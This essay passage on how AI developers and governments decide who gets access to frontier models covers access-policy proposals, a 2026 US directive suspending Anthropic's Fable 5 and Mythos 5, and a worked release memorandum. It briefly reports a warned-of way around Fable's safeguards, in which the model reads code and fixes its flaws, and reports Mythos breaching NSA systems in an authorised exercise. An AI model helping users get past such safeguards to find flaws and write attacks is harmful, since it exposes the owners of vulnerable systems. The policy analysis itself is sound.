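Outside evaluators can improve the evidence, as METR did for gpt-oss, but a developer might not ask them whether to release the model. An evaluator has more influence if it can publish its objections and doesn't depend on the developer for most of its income.

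Pay can also distort a decision. Suppose an executive will get $500,000 if a model launches this quarter, but would lose $2 million if it later did serious harm. The executive can expect to gain financially from a launch as long as the probability of serious harm is below 25%, whereas the threshold for open weights in the earlier example was 10%. The company could instead pay the bonus for a sound review, whether or not the model launches. Shares are harder to deal with because their price may also depend on the launch.

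Most of the evidence that these checks work comes from single cases and plausible reasoning. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal tests can stop a launch, but the model's faults also made it a worse product. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often their safety teams objected, how often management followed the advice, and what happened afterwards.

### Access rules in safety frameworks

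In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) proposed that developers commit in advance to rules for giving and withdrawing access. They found that most frameworks covered the danger of a model but not how to choose its users. OpenAI's framework, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted.

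Under the proposed Responsible Access Policy, the developer would test what the model can do under each style of access, and assess the skills, time and resources of each group of users. It would then publish the conditions for giving a group access or taking it away, and identify who is accountable. If the evidence was unclear, the developer could first observe how a group used the model through a closely monitored API.

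Kembery and Reed suggest summarising the results in a matrix. The rows are governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public. The columns are a chat window, an ordinary API, a fine-tuning API and downloadable weights. Each cell shows whether there is strong evidence that this access would be safe and beneficial, whether more research is needed, or whether the harm might outweigh the benefit. For example, researchers might have clear approval to use a fine-tuning API but not to download the weights.

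They also warn that a policy nobody can carry out could weaken support for legislation without improving decisions. Definitions should be precise enough for outsiders to tell when a developer has broken its own rules.

The developers' 2026 frameworks still rely mainly on capability. Anthropic's policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, and OpenAI reviews safety before each wider stage of use. These rules help a company decide when to take more care, but not whether to give a particular clinic, foreign bank or independent researcher access. Both companies vet customers for their most capable security models, but unless they publish their criteria, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the company applied them fairly.

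### The US directive of June 2026

The most disputed access decision of 2026 began with a voluntary US government scheme for reviewing advanced models, set out in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed officials to develop a classified test of cyber abilities and had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models were advanced enough to count. Developers could give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and could choose those partners together with officials. Tech Policy Press reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days. The order also stated that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing.

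Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used other laws to order Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Before the order, officials had tried to get Anthropic to pause its release of Fable 5, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, but Anthropic says they never explained why.

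Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. O'Brien reports that OpenAI had not named them and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

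In mid-July, two people told CNBC that the White House was now choosing which organisations could use the newest models. One source said future releases would need explicit approval for each partner. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also quotes a White House official as saying that testing was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

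The sources were anonymous, so their account of future policy may be unreliable. But the official's denial does not fit the order of 12 June, which overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use its models. MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten to impose export controls on companies that refuse. A company might therefore ask for approval even though no law requires it.

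### Reasons and objections

The government did not publish a detailed explanation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a US company had warned officials of a way around Fable's safeguards. The fear was that users could then use the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. The order cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the technology.

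Senator Mark Warner gave a more alarming possible reason. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* quotes him as saying that the head of the NSA told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. No government agency has confirmed this. Even if it is true, it shows how dangerous Mythos could be but doesn't show how easily Fable's users could get past the safeguards.

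In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects to both the evidence and the procedure. The company says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, in which a user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It claims that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and fair.

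Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reached a similar view independently of Anthropic. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. About 100 security leaders signed a letter arguing that the ban disarmed defenders, as Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*.

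Both sides were arguing about marginal risk. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing it down, and officials may have had classified evidence that Stamos had not seen. But if the method revealed only abilities that other public models already had, the ban prevented little misuse and took a tool away from defenders.

Critics also found it strange that Mythos, the less restricted model, came back before Fable. That order can make sense because a small group of known defenders used Mythos, while anyone could use Fable, but it does not justify the original ban.

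Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected to how the government was choosing companies, saying there was "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection would apply even if every choice had been correct, because a rejected company had no published criteria to appeal to.

Foreign defenders had even less influence. The exemption of 26 June covered foreign employees of the trusted partners, but the partners were American. Allies had already been negotiating separately for access to the earlier Mythos model. In May, Japan's finance minister said the US Treasury Secretary had cleared three large Japanese banks to use it, while European talks had stalled, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI*. In June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme for trusted partners in allied countries. ASPI's *US export control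 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) argues that reliability is the main issue for allies, because Washington can withdraw a model overnight. A foreign hospital that uses a US model for cyber defence should therefore keep a tested substitute.

### From an unpublished framework to a voluntary accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". Developers would limit their own employees' access during the 30-day review and log who used the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the public could not see which models were covered or who the trusted partners were.

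Keeping the review framework secret favours large companies, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, because they had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. The government has a good reason to keep its cyber tests secret, since attackers could learn from them, but a much weaker reason to hide the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

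Since October, federal policy has focused more on companies' internal controls. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that enforces fixes. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

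On 3 December, the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to meet minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps could make models safer, but they do not settle who should get access to them.

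The government's testing centre has become weaker. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Closer ties to the White House might bring it more money and attention, but could also make it harder to publish findings that the administration dislikes.

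A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be in early February 2027.

### Who has the legal power

Governments can block access more easily than they can secure it for people who need it.

| Authority | Power over access | Main limit |
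|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Can require licences for exports, and in June treated remote use of a hosted model as an export | Its earlier published opinions took the opposite view of remote use |
| European Commission | Can evaluate general-purpose models, fine their providers, and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Can't make a foreign developer offer its model in Europe |
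| California | Requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines for breaches | Its frontier AI law has no licensing system for releases |

The American power is the fastest but the least settled. The Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it might not have had this authority in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers.

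The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a clearer procedure and, from August 2026, enforcement powers over general-purpose models. But these powers were little help to European banks that wanted access to Mythos. Rzeczpospolita reports that Brussels was reluctant even to mention the Act's rules on systemic risk in its talks, for fear that the talks would end. California's law mainly gives the public information, which can help people challenge a decision, but the law does not let the state approve each release.

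Open weights are harder for any of these authorities to control. Critics of a ban argue that people share published files worldwide within minutes, so only law-abiding users would obey the ban. MacCarthy replies that a US ban could still apply to download sites and cloud companies, which would keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users. This might deter opportunistic attackers, but it would do much less against a foreign state that already has the files. MacCarthy accepts that dealing with such a state would require international cooperation.

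Commey also divides responsibility among organisations. A developer chooses the form of release, a cloud provider can check identities and offer emergency access, and a hospital decides whether to run a model on its own machines. Each needs different evidence, so a developer's approval should not replace the hospital's decision.

### A release memorandum

The person making an access decision should record it in a short memorandum before launch. Commey recommends that the memorandum cover the period of the decision, the affected groups, each group's chance of getting the capability with and without a release, the evidence on how access leads to harm or protection, and the events that would reopen the decision. It should also list the options, the decision rule, any dissent, the decision's owner and a review date.

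The invented example below uses the earlier payoff table for a model that finds software flaws. It assumes that sophisticated attackers take six months on average to find a substitute and clinics take two years.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Give 60 selected defenders hosted access for six months from 11 January 2027, including 10 companies that maintain software for clinics |
| Owner | The chief executive, with separate approval from the head of safety |
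| Probability of high danger | 12%, from estimates of 1%, 5% and 30% |
| Options and their expected values at 12% | Open weights −51, public hosted access 23, defender-first window 37, withholding −2 |
| Affected groups | Under restriction, 63% of sophisticated attackers and 22% of clinics would have a substitute by July; public release would give it to all of them |
| Decision rule | Choose the option with the highest expected value at the average of the experts' estimates, a rule fixed before they gave them |
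| Weakest assumption | Defenders will fix their systems in time; a typical one has about a 50% chance |
| Dissent | The head of product trusts the 5% estimate and prefers public hosted access; the clinics' adviser wants 20 places for their suppliers |
| Review date | 12 April 2027, with an outside evaluator present |
| Events that reopen the decision within seven days | An open-weight model matches this one at writing attacks; a partner leaks its access; a substitute's cost per attack falls by half; fewer than 40% of partners have installed the critical fixes by 1 April |

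The weakest assumption should have its own entry because the choice could change if it is wrong. The window's estimated loss of 40 units when danger is high assumes that defenders finish in time. If the loss would rise to 250 units when they don't, a 50% chance of success gives an average loss of 145, just below the level of about 157 at which public hosted access becomes better. The developer should therefore check before January how quickly its partners can install fixes.

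Dissenters should write their own entries, so that the owner can't make their objections sound weaker. Someone other than the owner should be able to call an early review, because the owner may not want to admit a mistake. Details that would help attackers can go in a confidential annex, and the developer can publish the rest.

Governments should meet the same standard when they overrule a developer. Anthropic says the letter of 12 June contained no specific details of the security concern. Officials may have had good reasons to keep their evidence secret, but they could still have published the options they considered, the groups that would lose access, a review date and the conditions for lifting the ban.

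### Judging a decision by its process

A decision can be good or reckless regardless of how it turns out. At a 12% probability of high danger, public hosted access has a lower expected value than the window, but there is still an 88% chance that the model is not highly dangerous. If it isn't, a developer that chose public access would probably claim that the outcome proved it right.

In an invented example, severe harm follows 4% of a careful developer's releases and 12% of a careless developer's. An observer starts out thinking a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. One release without severe harm raises the probability that the developer is careful only from 50% to 52%. One release with severe harm lowers it from 50% to 25%, so harm is stronger evidence but doesn't prove carelessness. Even after ten releases without severe harm, the probability is only about 70%, if the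 outcomes are independent.

Reviewers should begin with what the decision-maker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. They can check whether the decision-maker fixed the rule before seeing the estimates, considered serious alternatives, consulted the people most exposed and answered the strongest objection. If possible, they should read the original memorandum before learning the outcome, because people who know how a decision ended tend to overestimate how predictable the result was.

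Outcomes become more informative over many decisions. If a developer has made 50 releases, each with an estimated 4% chance of causing severe harm, it should expect about two of them to do so. Eight would be a strong reason to examine how it makes its estimates, even if every memorandum looked thorough.

A fair review of the June directive would likewise need to establish what evidence officials had on 12 June, whether they compared Fable with other public models, and whether they considered a narrower order that would have let defenders keep their access. The lack of a known attack through Fable does not prove that the ban worked, and the government's decision to restore access after 18 days does not prove that the ban was wrong, since Anthropic had agreed to new security measures by then.
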